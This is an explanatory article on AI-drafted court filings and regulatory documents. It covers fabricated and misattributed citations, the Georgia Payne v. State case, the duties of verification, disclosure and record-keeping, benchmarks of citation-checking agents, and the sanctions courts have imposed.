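# Provenance and disclosure duties for AI-drafted legal and regulatory documents

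## What AI-drafted legal documents are and which duties attach to them

An AI-drafted legal document is a court filing, contract, compliance report or official paper for which generative AI supplied some or all of the wording. Generative AI here means software that writes new text in answer to a prompt. Most of it runs on large language models, which learn from huge bodies of text how to continue a passage plausibly. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports that lawyers, judges and self-represented litigants (parties who appear in court without a lawyer) use it.

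Some of these documents cite court decisions that do not exist, or real decisions that do not support the claims they are cited for. Courts and professional bodies have responded with duties to check the document, take responsibility for it, tell the court that AI was used, tell the client, and keep a record of the work. People often speak of these as one duty, usually called disclosure. A murder case from Georgia shows how they differ.

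### One filing, from prompt to judgment

Hannah Payne is serving a life sentence plus 13 years for murder and other offences in Clayton County, Georgia. She asked the trial court for a new trial. Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney, wrote a brief opposing the request and drafted the order that the judge would sign if the State won. She used AI software for both. Justice Land (2026), writing for the Georgia Supreme Court in *Payne v. State*, set out what followed.

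Leslie told the justices that she had used "traditional and AI research tools" and had wanted to explain the legal principles more fully, according to Court TV's *Prosecutor apologizes for fictitious cases cited by AI in Supreme Court brief* (2026). She put case references from the software into the brief and the proposed order without looking them up. Somebody edited the order from Leslie's 37 pages to the 33 that Judge Jewel Scott issued in September 2025, but both versions contained the same number of citations, according to a comparison in Law&Crime's *'Citations to cases that don't exist'*.

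When the judge issued the prosecutor's draft, it became the court's ruling. Nobody questioned the citations for six months. Payne's appeal lawyer later apologised to the justices and said he sometimes did not read every case in an opponent's brief. The justices checked the citations and, after the oral argument in March 2026, ordered the State to explain nine of those in the trial court's order. Leslie then admitted using AI, identified twelve more bad citations in her trial-court briefing and withdrew nine authorities from her brief on appeal.

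In May the court cancelled the order, sent the case back, and instructed that neither side's lawyer write the new one. It suspended Leslie from appearing before it for six months. It did not decide the question Payne had brought.

### What a citation is, and how a model invents one

One of the cases in the trial court's order was *Hamm v. State*, 294 Ga. 791, 795 (2014). The citation refers to volume 294 of the Georgia Reports, a decision that begins on page 791, and a passage on page 795. Lawyers call that last number a pincite. Anyone who cites a case this way asserts that the decision exists and that the passage supports the sentence before the citation. Courts care about both because American lawyers argue largely from earlier decisions, so a false citation amounts to made-up law.

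*Hamm* exists, but it does not stand for what the order cited it for. That makes it a misattributed citation. The same order relied on *Bryant v. State*, 268 Ga. App. 362 (2004), which appears not to exist at all, a fabricated citation. Nothing in the look of the two lines tells them apart. There are hybrids too. Liu and colleagues give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", where the volume and page are real but lead to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

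Why would software produce a *Bryant*? Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give an account in two parts, one for each stage of training. In the first stage a model learns the distribution of a large body of text, so that likely strings get high probability. Split the plausible strings into a valid set *V* and an erroneous set *E*. Anyone can then turn the model into a true-or-false classifier by counting a string as valid when its probability exceeds 1/|*E*|. Kalai and colleagues prove that

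$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the rate at which the model generates errors, and err with the subscript iiv ("is it valid") is the classifier's error rate on an even mix of valid strings and random errors. The term δ measures miscalibration, which they argue is small after this stage. Loosely, where no pattern in the text separates true strings from false ones, the model will generate false ones, even if its training text contained no mistakes. In their birthday example, each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and no rule connects name to date. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has just finished this stage should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

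The explanation for birthdays also fits legal citations well, though this is an inference. A model easily learns the form of a Georgia citation because it follows a pattern, but which case begins at volume 268, page 362 is as arbitrary as a birthday. The model therefore gets the form right and, if the case rarely appeared in its training data, fills in the rest with plausible details.

The second stage of training ought to correct this, but Kalai and colleagues say it fails to because of how models are scored. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. They propose tests that subtract points for errors. With a penalty of nine points, answering improves the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. Courts judge briefs more like the proposed tests, since a missing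 authority weakens an argument but an invented one can lead a court to bar the lawyer from appearing.

The problem is not necessarily permanent. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the research, rejects the idea that such errors are inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a decision of the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) cited that page while writing that the problem "has no end in sight", which goes further than OpenAI does.

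### What a legal database adds

The usual remedy for invented citations is retrieval. Before the model writes, the software searches a database of real decisions and statutes and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. Invented cases become rarer because the model no longer has to reconstruct citations from training. Errors still occur when the search returns nothing useful and the model guesses, as it was trained to do, or when the search finds the right passage but the output goes beyond what the passage supports. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight retrieval systems on European data protection law and a national civil code. It found unsupported or contradicted statements in between under a tenth and nearly half of answers, and the systems did especially badly on questions built on a false assumption. *Evaluating large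 language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) also reports that hallucinations persist in the best models despite retrieval.

A worked example in *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) shows how subtle the remaining errors can be. Someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The software answers yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). That rule is real and does set a 30-day limit for appeals, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. This mistake only makes the person file sooner than necessary, but telling someone with a 30-day limit that they have 60 days could make them miss the deadline and lose the appeal.

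Something similar happened in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026). Steven Howe, a court-appointed defence lawyer, had a staff member upload the case documents to CoCounsel, the AI tool of the legal database Westlaw, which wrote a first draft of his brief. In the passages that the judges challenged, every authority was real, but three of the quotations were not, and the brief described an earlier decision as reversing a sentence enhancement that the court had upheld. Legal databases can also hold false text. When a New York judge attached an invented case to a 2023 sanctions opinion as a warning, Westlaw and Lexis both included the invented case's full text for a few days, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

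### Why judges rely on documents they cannot fully check

Judges don't have time to look up every case in every brief, so courts divide the work: each side's lawyer vouches for a filing, the opponent looks for mistakes, and the judge and clerks test what is in dispute. Proposed orders strain this arrangement most, because the judge has already chosen a winner and is reading the winner's account of why. Having lawyers draft orders is common in many state courts, according to *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy about a Georgia divorce ruling with the same defect as Payne's. Berman (2026), in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*, describes another such ruling, in a June 2026 school district case. The winning side's lawyer had drafted the order, and the Georgia Court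 of Appeals called the result "regrettable". Georgia's appellate judges have now had three such orders before them in about a year.

Liu and colleagues point out that when filers don't check their documents, opposing counsel, clerks and judges have to. This work is growing because newer models put more citations into each document and choose less familiar cases. A regulator reading a company's report is often worse placed than a judge to catch errors, since no opposing party has a reason to check the footnotes. Nobody knows how many errors go undetected. The UNC librarians note that the only visible instances are those where someone got caught and a court reported it.

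### From spell-checker to full draft

Most filings have had some software help. This ranges from spell-checkers to tools that shorten a paragraph, search engines that summarise cases, and systems that write a first draft for a lawyer to revise. At the far end, a lawyer files the model's text almost unchanged.

Lawyers do not always describe accurately where their use of AI falls on this range. In *Fletcher*, Heather Hersh said that she had used AI only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. Faced with 16 fabricated quotations, the judges found that AI had drafted a substantial portion of her reply brief, if not all. Human work on an AI draft also does not ensure that its errors are removed. Howe spent six hours working on the CoCounsel draft of his main brief and still filed it with the false quotations.

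The risk in an AI-drafted document depends more on whether the software supplied or altered any legal authority in it than on how much of the text it wrote. For example, a tool that tidies prose can replace a word inside a quotation with a synonym, and a lawyer who accepts the change has misquoted a court without asking AI for any law.

### Five duties

The table sets out the duties and how each fared in Payne's case.

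| Duty | What it requires | Owed mainly to | In *Payne* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking that each source exists, matches the quotation and supports the statement | The court | Leslie skipped it before filing |
| Responsibility | Answering for the contents, whatever tool produced them | The court | Leslie accepted it in full, afterwards |
| Disclosure | Telling the court or regulator about the AI use | The court or regulator | Leslie did so when the justices demanded an explanation |
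| Informing the client | Telling the client about the AI use and, where necessary, getting consent | The client | A prosecutor has no private client; the nearest equivalent is the district attorney |
| Record-keeping | Keeping a dated account of how the document came about and who checked it | Anyone who must later reconstruct the work | The opinion describes an explanation written afterwards and no record from the time |

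Leslie had disclosed her AI use by the end of March 2026, but that did not make *Bryant v. State* a real case. If she had disclosed it on the first page of her first brief, the judge would have had a useful reason to look harder at it. The citations would still have been false, and she would still have breached the Georgia Supreme Court's Rule 7, which requires lawyers to check their filings carefully for accuracy.

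A lawyer might instead use the same software to draft a brief, read every cited decision, confirm every quotation, and never mention AI. Justice Land wrote that the court has "no rule against the responsible use" of such software, and nothing in the opinion would make that brief improper. It would now be a breach in Cherokee County, where judges, citing Payne's case, require lawyers and self-represented litigants to disclose AI use and certify their citations, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers when tools used in court* (2026). The Fulton County Superior Court's *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (2026) has set rules for one judge's division in Atlanta since July, and it extends to proposed orders. A false citation is a breach in every Georgia court, but an accurate brief that doesn't disclose AI use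 may be proper in some and improper in others.

Responsibility is a separate duty from verification and applies whether or not anyone checked the document. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal judge reprimanded a former government lawyer over fabricated quotations and held lawyers answerable for errors "regardless of how they came to appear in the brief". It is less settled how far responsibility extends to a lawyer's superiors. The Georgia justices admonished the district attorney's office along with Leslie. Two of them dissented from admonishing the office, reasoning that a district attorney has to be able to trust her staff and that this one had already apologised and disciplined Leslie.

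Duties to the client are separate from duties to the court. The Sixth Circuit said a careful lawyer may need to consider whether to tell clients about AI use or obtain their informed consent. If the Clayton County district attorney had approved the software in writing beforehand, that would have covered her side of the matter, but the justices would still have received the same nine citations. A lawyer could also file a brief with no errors after entering a client's confidential information into a tool the client had never heard of.

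Record-keeping tends to become important only after something has gone wrong. When the Fifth Circuit judges asked Hersh how she had verified her brief, she did not describe any steps, and they concluded that she had taken none. A careful lawyer with no notes could have trouble answering the same question. A complete log of prompts and outputs, however, is evidence of a breach if nobody checked the outputs.

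Provenance, disclosure and audit trails are related but distinct. A document's provenance is which person, source or tool each part came from. Leslie's proposed order had an AI provenance from the day she drafted it, whether or not anyone knew. Disclosure is the act of revealing that provenance, which she did months later. An audit trail is a record, made during the drafting and checking, that would let someone else reconstruct both.

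In *Farris*, Howe had disclosed nothing about how the briefs were written. The judges got their first hint by accident, from a file he had submitted under the name "CoCounsel Skill Results". They ordered him to say who wrote the briefs, whether generative AI was used, how he had checked the citations and whether he had used AI in the lower court. An audit trail would already have contained most of the answers. Howe gave the tool and the hours in his reply, but identified the person who ran the software only as "staff".

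## Verification: what it takes to check an AI-drafted citation

The judges in *Farris* asked Howe how he had checked his citations. A full answer would have described several checks, because no single check catches every kind of error. Verifying a citation means ruling out all five kinds that Liu and colleagues identified in real filings: non-existent cases, mismatched names, wrong pages, misquotations and misstated holdings.

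### Five errors and the check for each

In a Nevada federal case, a self-represented plaintiff cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". No such case exists, and a search of any good case database will return no results.

A mismatched name is a little harder to spot. A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with the Westlaw number 2019 WL 1396975, which belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a New York federal decision. Confirming that the number exists would not catch this error, so the checker has to open the record and compare the names.

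Lawyers were citing wrong pages before AI drafting. In *Gametek v. Zynga*, for example, a lawyer cited page 67 of a Supreme Court decision for something on page 68. To catch that error, a checker needs a copy with the official page numbers, which many free copies lack.

To catch a misquotation, the checker searches the cited decision for the exact words. In *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive Software*, the plaintiff quoted a sentence on courts' power to punish bad faith that doesn't appear in the cited source, *Chambers v. NASCO*, a real Supreme Court decision.

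No search will find a misstated holding (what a court decided on a point of law). Somebody has to read the decision and compare it with the sentence in the brief. In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, the defendant's lawyer wrote that a Pennsylvania appeal court had required defamation plaintiffs to show the precise content and origin of the statement. The decision is real but contains no such requirement.

This last group of errors is large. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin's public database of court matters involving AI errors listed 2,203 matters in October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. In 933, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. A filer who only checks that each case exists would miss those errors.

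### When a real source does not license the claim

A citation can pass all five checks and still mislead. Taranukhin and Shwartz propose a stricter test called legal warrant. A source warrants a claim only if it exists, supports the claim, applies in the relevant court and circumstances, is current on the relevant date, and has the legal status the writer gives it. The answer about the Veterans Affairs appeal failed this test because its source did not apply in the circumstances.

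An accurate quotation can still misstate the law if the case has since been overruled. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) reports an answer in which Lexis+ AI, a commercial research tool, gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as the law on abortion restrictions, although the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. A quotation may also be accurate and relevant but come from a dissent, which isn't the law. Procedural posture, meaning the stage a case has reached, matters too. For example, a decision about what a plaintiff must allege at the start of a lawsuit does not settle what she must prove at trial.

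For these checks a lawyer needs the facts of the client's case, which no case database contains, and a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision. Taranukhin and Shwartz accept that a lawyer may ask a court to extend or change the law, but presenting a dissent or an analogy as settled law fails the test.

The evidence is thin so far. The researchers wrote 18 short answers to six prompts by hand and labelled 42 pairs of claim and source, deliberately choosing real, on-topic sources. The exercise shows that people can label whether a source supports a claim separately from whether the source exists. It does not measure how often deployed software cites sources that don't support its claims.

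### How often models invent citations

There are better numbers on fabrication itself. Liu and colleagues collected filings that contained AI errors and worked backwards to 92 prompts that could have produced them. One prompt supplies a plaintiff's finances and asks for an objection, with relevant cases, to a magistrate judge's recommendation to deny a fee waiver. They ran the prompts on eight generations of ChatGPT from late 2023 to late 2025, each the default free version at the time. They looked up the more than 8,000 resulting citations in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database run by a nonprofit.

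The early GPT-3.5 models fabricated about a quarter of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model, from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.001). These rates are minimums, because Liu and colleagues counted only nonexistent cases and case names that do not match their numbers.

It is not clear why the rate rose. The shift to less familiar cases may be part of the reason. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmarks, with a median of over 500 later citations, while the median for GPT-4o models fell as low as 105. But the GPT-4o models drew on the widest range of cases and had the lowest fabrication rate, so obscurity alone does not explain the rise. GPT-5.1 is about a year old and the figures come from unedited drafts, so they provide little evidence about a current model with a legal database attached.

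In *LegalCiteBench* (2026), which tested models without access to a database, explicitly telling models to admit when they didn't know made some of them less likely to confidently fabricate citations, but did not make their citations correct more often.

### What a checking agent catches

Models may also be able to check citations. Liu and colleagues built a test of this from 1,300 short passages. A thousand came from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, early enough to be free of AI text, and they planted errors of the five kinds in half of these. The other 300 were AI-written statements of what real cases held, which the researchers checked by hand.

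They then ran several models as agents, meaning software that chooses its own next step. Each agent could look up a citation, open an opinion, search inside it or search the web, for up to 30 steps per passage. They also ran Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial agent, with the Opus 4.8 model.

Two numbers describe a checker. Recall is the share of real errors that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. The F1 score combines them:

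$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

| | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case, share caught | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched name, share caught | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page, share caught | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation, share caught | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misstated holding, share caught | 83.2% | 66.4% |
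| All errors (recall) | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| F1 | 55.0% | 68.8% |

GPT-5 caught only 58.2% of the errors without the tools, so access to the opinions matters a great deal. With the tools it caught most errors, but about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. Claude Code raised far fewer false alarms but missed far more errors, including nearly all the wrong page numbers. A law clerk screening hundreds of briefs may prefer fewer false alarms, while a lawyer about to sign one should probably prefer to catch more errors.

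Many of the misses look fixable. Of those Liu and colleagues examined, 36.7% happened because the agent ran out of steps, and 30.6% because it stopped early, overlooked a citation or returned its answer in the wrong format. The GPT-5 agent repeated searches in about half of the passages.

The cause of the false alarms is harder to fix. The test included 132 genuine citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as errors and GPT-5 flagged 25%, while Claude Code, which often searched for the opinion itself, flagged about 11%. A lawyer who ran a weak checker over an opponent's brief could wrongly accuse the opponent of inventing cases.

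### A brief with 40 citations

Suppose a model drafts a brief with 40 citations and nobody edits it. Let each citation have a 6.57% chance of being fabricated, independently of the others. The chance of at least one fabrication is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0657)^{40} \approx 0.93$$

and the average number is between two and three. Now run a checker that catches 84.4% of fabrications, and remove everything it correctly flags. Each citation has a 0.0657 × 0.156 ≈ 0.0102 chance of being a fabrication that survives, so the chance that at least one survives is

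$$1 - (1 - 0.0102)^{40} \approx 0.34$$

On these assumptions about a third of such briefs would still reach the court with an invented case in them.

The assumptions distort the result in different directions. Errors are probably not independent, because a model that knows little about a topic will tend to invent several cases on it. If half of all briefs contained no fabrications and the other half contained them at double the rate, the average would be unchanged, but the chance that a given brief has at least one fabrication would drop from 93% to about 50%.

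The 34% is also too high for fabrications. The 84.4% covers all five kinds of error, while the 6.57% counts only non-existent cases and mismatched names, and the GPT-5 agent caught every one of those in the test. Some could still get through in practice. Judging by the percentages, the test contained only about 88 such errors, and catching all of them is compatible with a true miss rate of around 3%, which would leave a fabrication in roughly 8% of briefs. The planted non-existent cases were also easy to catch, because Liu and colleagues placed them in series of law reports that do not exist, whereas models more often invent a case in a real series.

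Neither percentage covers misquotations, wrong pages or misstated holdings, so the chance that the draft contains at least one wrong citation is higher. Checking also produces false alarms, about one per passage according to the published figures, or around ten for a brief of this length. The lawyer would look up roughly a third of the citations by hand, which is still less work than reading all 40.

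### Finding the case and reading the page

Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results on wrong pages largely to missing page numbers. About a fifth of the opinions their agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. But that can't be the whole explanation, because models also miss many wrong pages when they are given the page's text. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave 14 model configurations the text of the cited page and asked whether it supported the sentence. When Verma swapped in an unrelated case, the models detected the error 93% to 100% of the time. When only the page number changed, they detected it 37% to 61% of the time for citations in court opinions and 52% to 83% for citations in briefs.

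One of the altered citations supported a quotation about reading statements in context. Verma replaced the correct page, 364, with page 371, which is about competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supplied a supporting sentence that is not on the page. In about two-thirds of the GPT-5 misses, the explanation included a false claim that the page "expressly states" something. A lawyer who reads only the explanation would become more confident in a bad citation.

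Instructing the models to confirm the words on the page raised the catch rate for court opinions by 10 to 28 percentage points. It also raised false alarms, by as much as 25 points for one model. Some of the misses may not be real, since legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels only 84% to 88% of the time. For quotations, a simpler check would have helped. An ordinary text search would have caught 92% of the GPT-5 misses that involved quoted words, because those words appeared nowhere on the page.

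Models do much better when asked whether an opinion supports a statement anywhere in its text. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) used a model to write 3,396 statements about recent decisions of New York's highest court, some accurate and some subtly wrong, and gave seven models the full opinion to judge each one. The best was right 97% of the time. Across all seven, the models accepted 4.3% of the statements that the opinion contradicted, but 15.4% of those it did not address. They wrongly accepted statements that swapped a majority's holding with a dissent's more often than statements that reversed the outcome, which is some quantitative evidence for the concern about legal status.

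Demir and Canbaz traced some of the hardest cases to general knowledge. One statement said an appeal was about leaving the scene of an accident, but the opinion mentions only the section number of the statute. Most models accepted the statement because that is what the section covers. Accepting it was an error under the test's strict standard, though many lawyers would accept the statement too.

Only eight of the 3,396 statements defeated all seven models. Their mistakes seldom coincide, so a second opinion is worth having.

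### When none of the answers is right

Most tests of legal AI include a correct answer among the options, but a lawyer looking for support may find that no case provides it. To test this situation, Demir used CaseHOLD, a set of 5,314 passages from US court opinions. Each passage has a blank in place of the description of what a cited case held, and the model chooses among five candidates to fill it. Demir added a "none of these" option and, in 1,670 items, replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

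Six generative models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so least often, and GPT-4o-mini, the oldest, did so most often. Demir also tested "decision models", which TypeSafe introduced in September 2026. They return a probability for each option and write no text. The most cautious of these, TypeSafe's Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the items without a correct one, but it also answered "none" in 26% of the items that had one.

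Combining models worked better. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only when a decision model from Perplexity gave the same one, and sent the rest to a person. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all items, while the share of correct answers fell only from 78.5% to 78.0%. But people had more to check, and the share of items sent to them even though the correct holding was on the list rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

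Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary lookup. Demir knows of no estimate of this ratio for legal work and so tried several values. If a wrong citation is ten times as bad, the best arrangement for most pairs of models sends more than half of the items to a person and leaves about 2% or fewer wrong. A ratio of ten may be too low, given the sanctions lawyers have received.

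The test is limited because Demir ran the generative models at their lowest reasoning settings, with one prompt and no search tools. A case can also lack authority in ways that a swapped holding doesn't capture, for instance when a later court has overruled it.

### Commercial research tools, then and now

Several vendors have advertised legal AI tools as free of invented citations. Magesh and colleagues ran the first preregistered test of such tools, with methods fixed in advance. They put more than 200 questions to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or falsely claimed that a source supported it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, which was less often than GPT-4, the general model used for comparison, but far more often than the advertising suggested.

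These results are now dated, and later tests have measured other things. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the tools that Westlaw and LexisNexis sell for comparing laws across all 50 states, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions on unemployment insurance. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and LexisNexis's 64%, while answering "yes" to every question would have scored 50%. A research system from the Stanford group reached 83%.

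The answer key also had errors. Government lawyers had compiled it over months but missed provisions in several states. After corrections, the Stanford system's accuracy rose to 92%. Afane and colleagues corrected the key only where their own system had appeared to be wrong, so the commercial systems' scores may be somewhat too low.

Human researchers also make mistakes, and any judgment of the software should allow for that. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) describes a blind comparison on 210 research questions in which lawyers averaged 71% accuracy and four AI products averaged about 80%. The lawyers did better on roughly a third of the question types, including those that required reconciling conflicting authorities. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part.

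The most demanding recent test, by the same company, is *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It gave 13 models, all released between February and June 2026, a web search, a case-law search and up to three hours for each of 413 questions written by practising lawyers. An answer passed only if it met every requirement on the lawyers' list and every source checked out. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9% of the questions with the tools and 8.7% without them.

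Opus 4.8 earned 85% of the available partial credit, and many failures were omissions, such as a missing exception or statute, so its 57% failure rate is not a hallucination rate. Across all the models, 4.3% of runs met every legal requirement and failed only because a cited link was invalid or did not lead to the authority claimed. The total share of answers with a bad source must be higher, since some wrong answers will also have had bad sources. Drozdov and colleagues also found that models that searched more were not more accurate, and that the strongest models spent their effort reading what they had found.

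Much therefore depends on the tool and the question, which affects how much less checking lawyers can do under the American Bar Association's Opinion 512 when they have good reason to trust a tool. None of these results would justify filing a citation without reading the source.

### Who can afford to check

US court decisions are public, but no single free collection of them is complete. PACER, the federal courts' own system, charges by the page, and commercial services can bill up to $100 per query. CourtListener is free, but it could not find about a tenth of the 27,949 citations that Liu and colleagues took from appeal briefs. It also does not show whether a decision is still good law. Official page numbers often come from commercial publishers and do not appear in the free copies.

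Without paying, self-represented litigants can confirm that most cases exist and read many of them. Checking the cited page number, or whether a later court has overruled the decision, may require a paid subscription. Liu and colleagues report that the share of AI errors in court made by people without lawyers has risen every year. They warn that if using AI responsibly requires a paid database, hiring a lawyer could be cheaper and safer than using AI.

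How easily people can check a citation depends partly on policy, as Canada shows. Its law societies fund CanLII, a free database of judgments from all Canadian courts, with generally complete coverage since 2001. When an Ontario tribunal dealt with AI-cited cases in 2025, it observed that checking whether they existed took only "a simple search on CanLII". An American judge can't assume that someone without a lawyer or a subscription could check as easily.

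## Responsibility: who courts sanction for false citations, and how

Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, sued the City of Aberdeen, Mississippi, over legal fees. In late 2025 both sides filed briefs that cited invented cases, four in the city's briefs and two in his. On each side, an out-of-state lawyer prepared the briefs with AI, and a Mississippi lawyer acting as local counsel signed them without reading them. All four lawyers said they learned of the invented cases when Judge Sharion Aycock ordered them to explain.

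In June 2026, the judge in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, found all four lawyers in breach and removed them from the case. She also barred the two drafters from her district's courts for two years, according to the Mississippi Free Press' *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers from Case*. The two local lawyers had signed the filings without knowing that anyone was using AI.

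### The powers judges use

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs or files a paper in a federal civil case, including a person without a lawyer, certifies after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. Judges ask what a reasonable person would have done when signing, so an honest belief that the cases were real is no defence, and a later correction doesn't undo the breach.

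Judges can also draw on other powers, and appeals have rules of their own.

| Power | What a judge must find | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 11 (federal trial courts) | No reasonable inquiry before signing | Opponents' fees, fines, compulsory training, referral to a disciplinary body |
| Section 1927 of Title 28, US Code | A lawyer multiplied the proceedings "unreasonably and vexatiously" | The opponent's resulting fees |
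| Appellate Rule 38 | The appeal was frivolous, even by accident | Damages to the winner and up to double costs |
| Appellate Rule 46(c) | Conduct unbecoming a member of the bar, or breach of a court rule | Fines and other professional discipline |
| Inherent power | Usually bad faith | Almost anything, including the end of the case |

Inherent power is a court's authority to control its proceedings without relying on a statute. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Judge Bush (2026) set out the Sixth Circuit's test for bad faith, which requires that the case was at least partly meritless, that the lawyer knew or should have known this, and that the lawyer had an improper motive. Two Tennessee lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, had filed more than two dozen fake citations and false statements of fact in appeals about a town fireworks show. Judge Bush reasoned that any reasonable lawyer knows a case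 is meritless if its only authority is fake, and that trying to win with fake authority is an improper purpose.

This brings bad faith close to carelessness. Judge Aycock went further in *Withers*, writing that relying on AI output without checking it "alone supports a finding" of bad faith, although she weighed the other circumstances before using the power. One argument for this view is that warnings about invented cases have been so widespread that a lawyer who files unchecked AI text in 2026 has knowingly taken the risk. The argument against it is that a lawyer who trusts a tool too much is not trying to deceive anyone, and Rule 11 already covers carelessness. The distinction matters because the harshest penalties usually depend on a finding of bad faith.

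In *Whiting*, Judge Bush accepted that some genuine case law might have supported the appeals, which made it hard to call them frivolous from the start. But he held that an appeal can also be frivolous as argued, because judges assess the arguments the parties make and should not have to construct better ones. Rule 38 allows only costs and fees, so he used the court's inherent power to add a fine.

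None of these powers requires proof that AI was involved. Irion and Egli refused to say whether they had used it, and the judges made no finding that they had, according to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026). In *State v. Smith*, decided in December 2026, a lawyer told the Nebraska Supreme Court that the passage citing two fictitious cases was written without generative AI. The justices struck the cases from the brief and referred the lawyer for possible discipline without determining where the cases came from, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026).

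English judges have a comparable range of powers. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025) the High Court listed public admonition, costs orders, striking out a case, referral to a regulator, contempt proceedings and referral to the police.

### From fines to lost cases

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) was the first of these cases to become widely known. Two New York lawyers filed a brief citing seven decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real. The panel listed for one fake decision included a real appeals judge, Patrick Higginbotham. Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes Castel's explanation that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", which ties the penalty to the wording of Rule 11.

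Fines of that size remained typical for two years. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that in April 2025 a New York magistrate judge put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000. That September, a California appeals court imposed a $10,000 fine in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, where a lawyer had filed 21 fabricated citations and quotations.

Other judges had begun to doubt that fines were enough. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama prisoner's lawsuit, Judge Anna Manasco decided in July 2025 that a fine would be insufficient. She publicly reprimanded three defence lawyers, took them off the case and referred them to the state bar.

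Courts then began to penalize the case itself. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, the plaintiffs' lawyers filed three briefs over five months that contained 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations. *Parade of Horribles*, a Washington State Bar Association article, recounts the December 2025 order, in which the judge struck the briefs, dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for good and fined the lead lawyer $15,500. The fine followed rates set by an Oregon appeals court of $500 for each invented case and $1,000 for each invented quotation.

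In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York case, a lawyer filed a motion to dismiss with numerous false citations. Judge Katherine Polk Failla asked him to explain, and his answer contained another false citation. Days before the hearing, he submitted a reply brief with more. In February 2026 she struck his client's submissions, entered judgment against the client and awarded the other side its fees, according to the National Law Review's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* (2026).

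The largest sums are usually opponents' legal fees rather than fines, because opponents now ask for the cost of dealing with invented cases. Fee orders in *Couvrette* came to more than $94,000 in March 2026, about six times the fine. In the same month, an Alabama judge ordered more than $55,000 in fees in *Heimkes v. Fairhope Motorcoach Resort* and recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise. These figures are from UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. Irion and Egli owe $15,000 each, plus double costs and more than $30,000 in opponents' fees.

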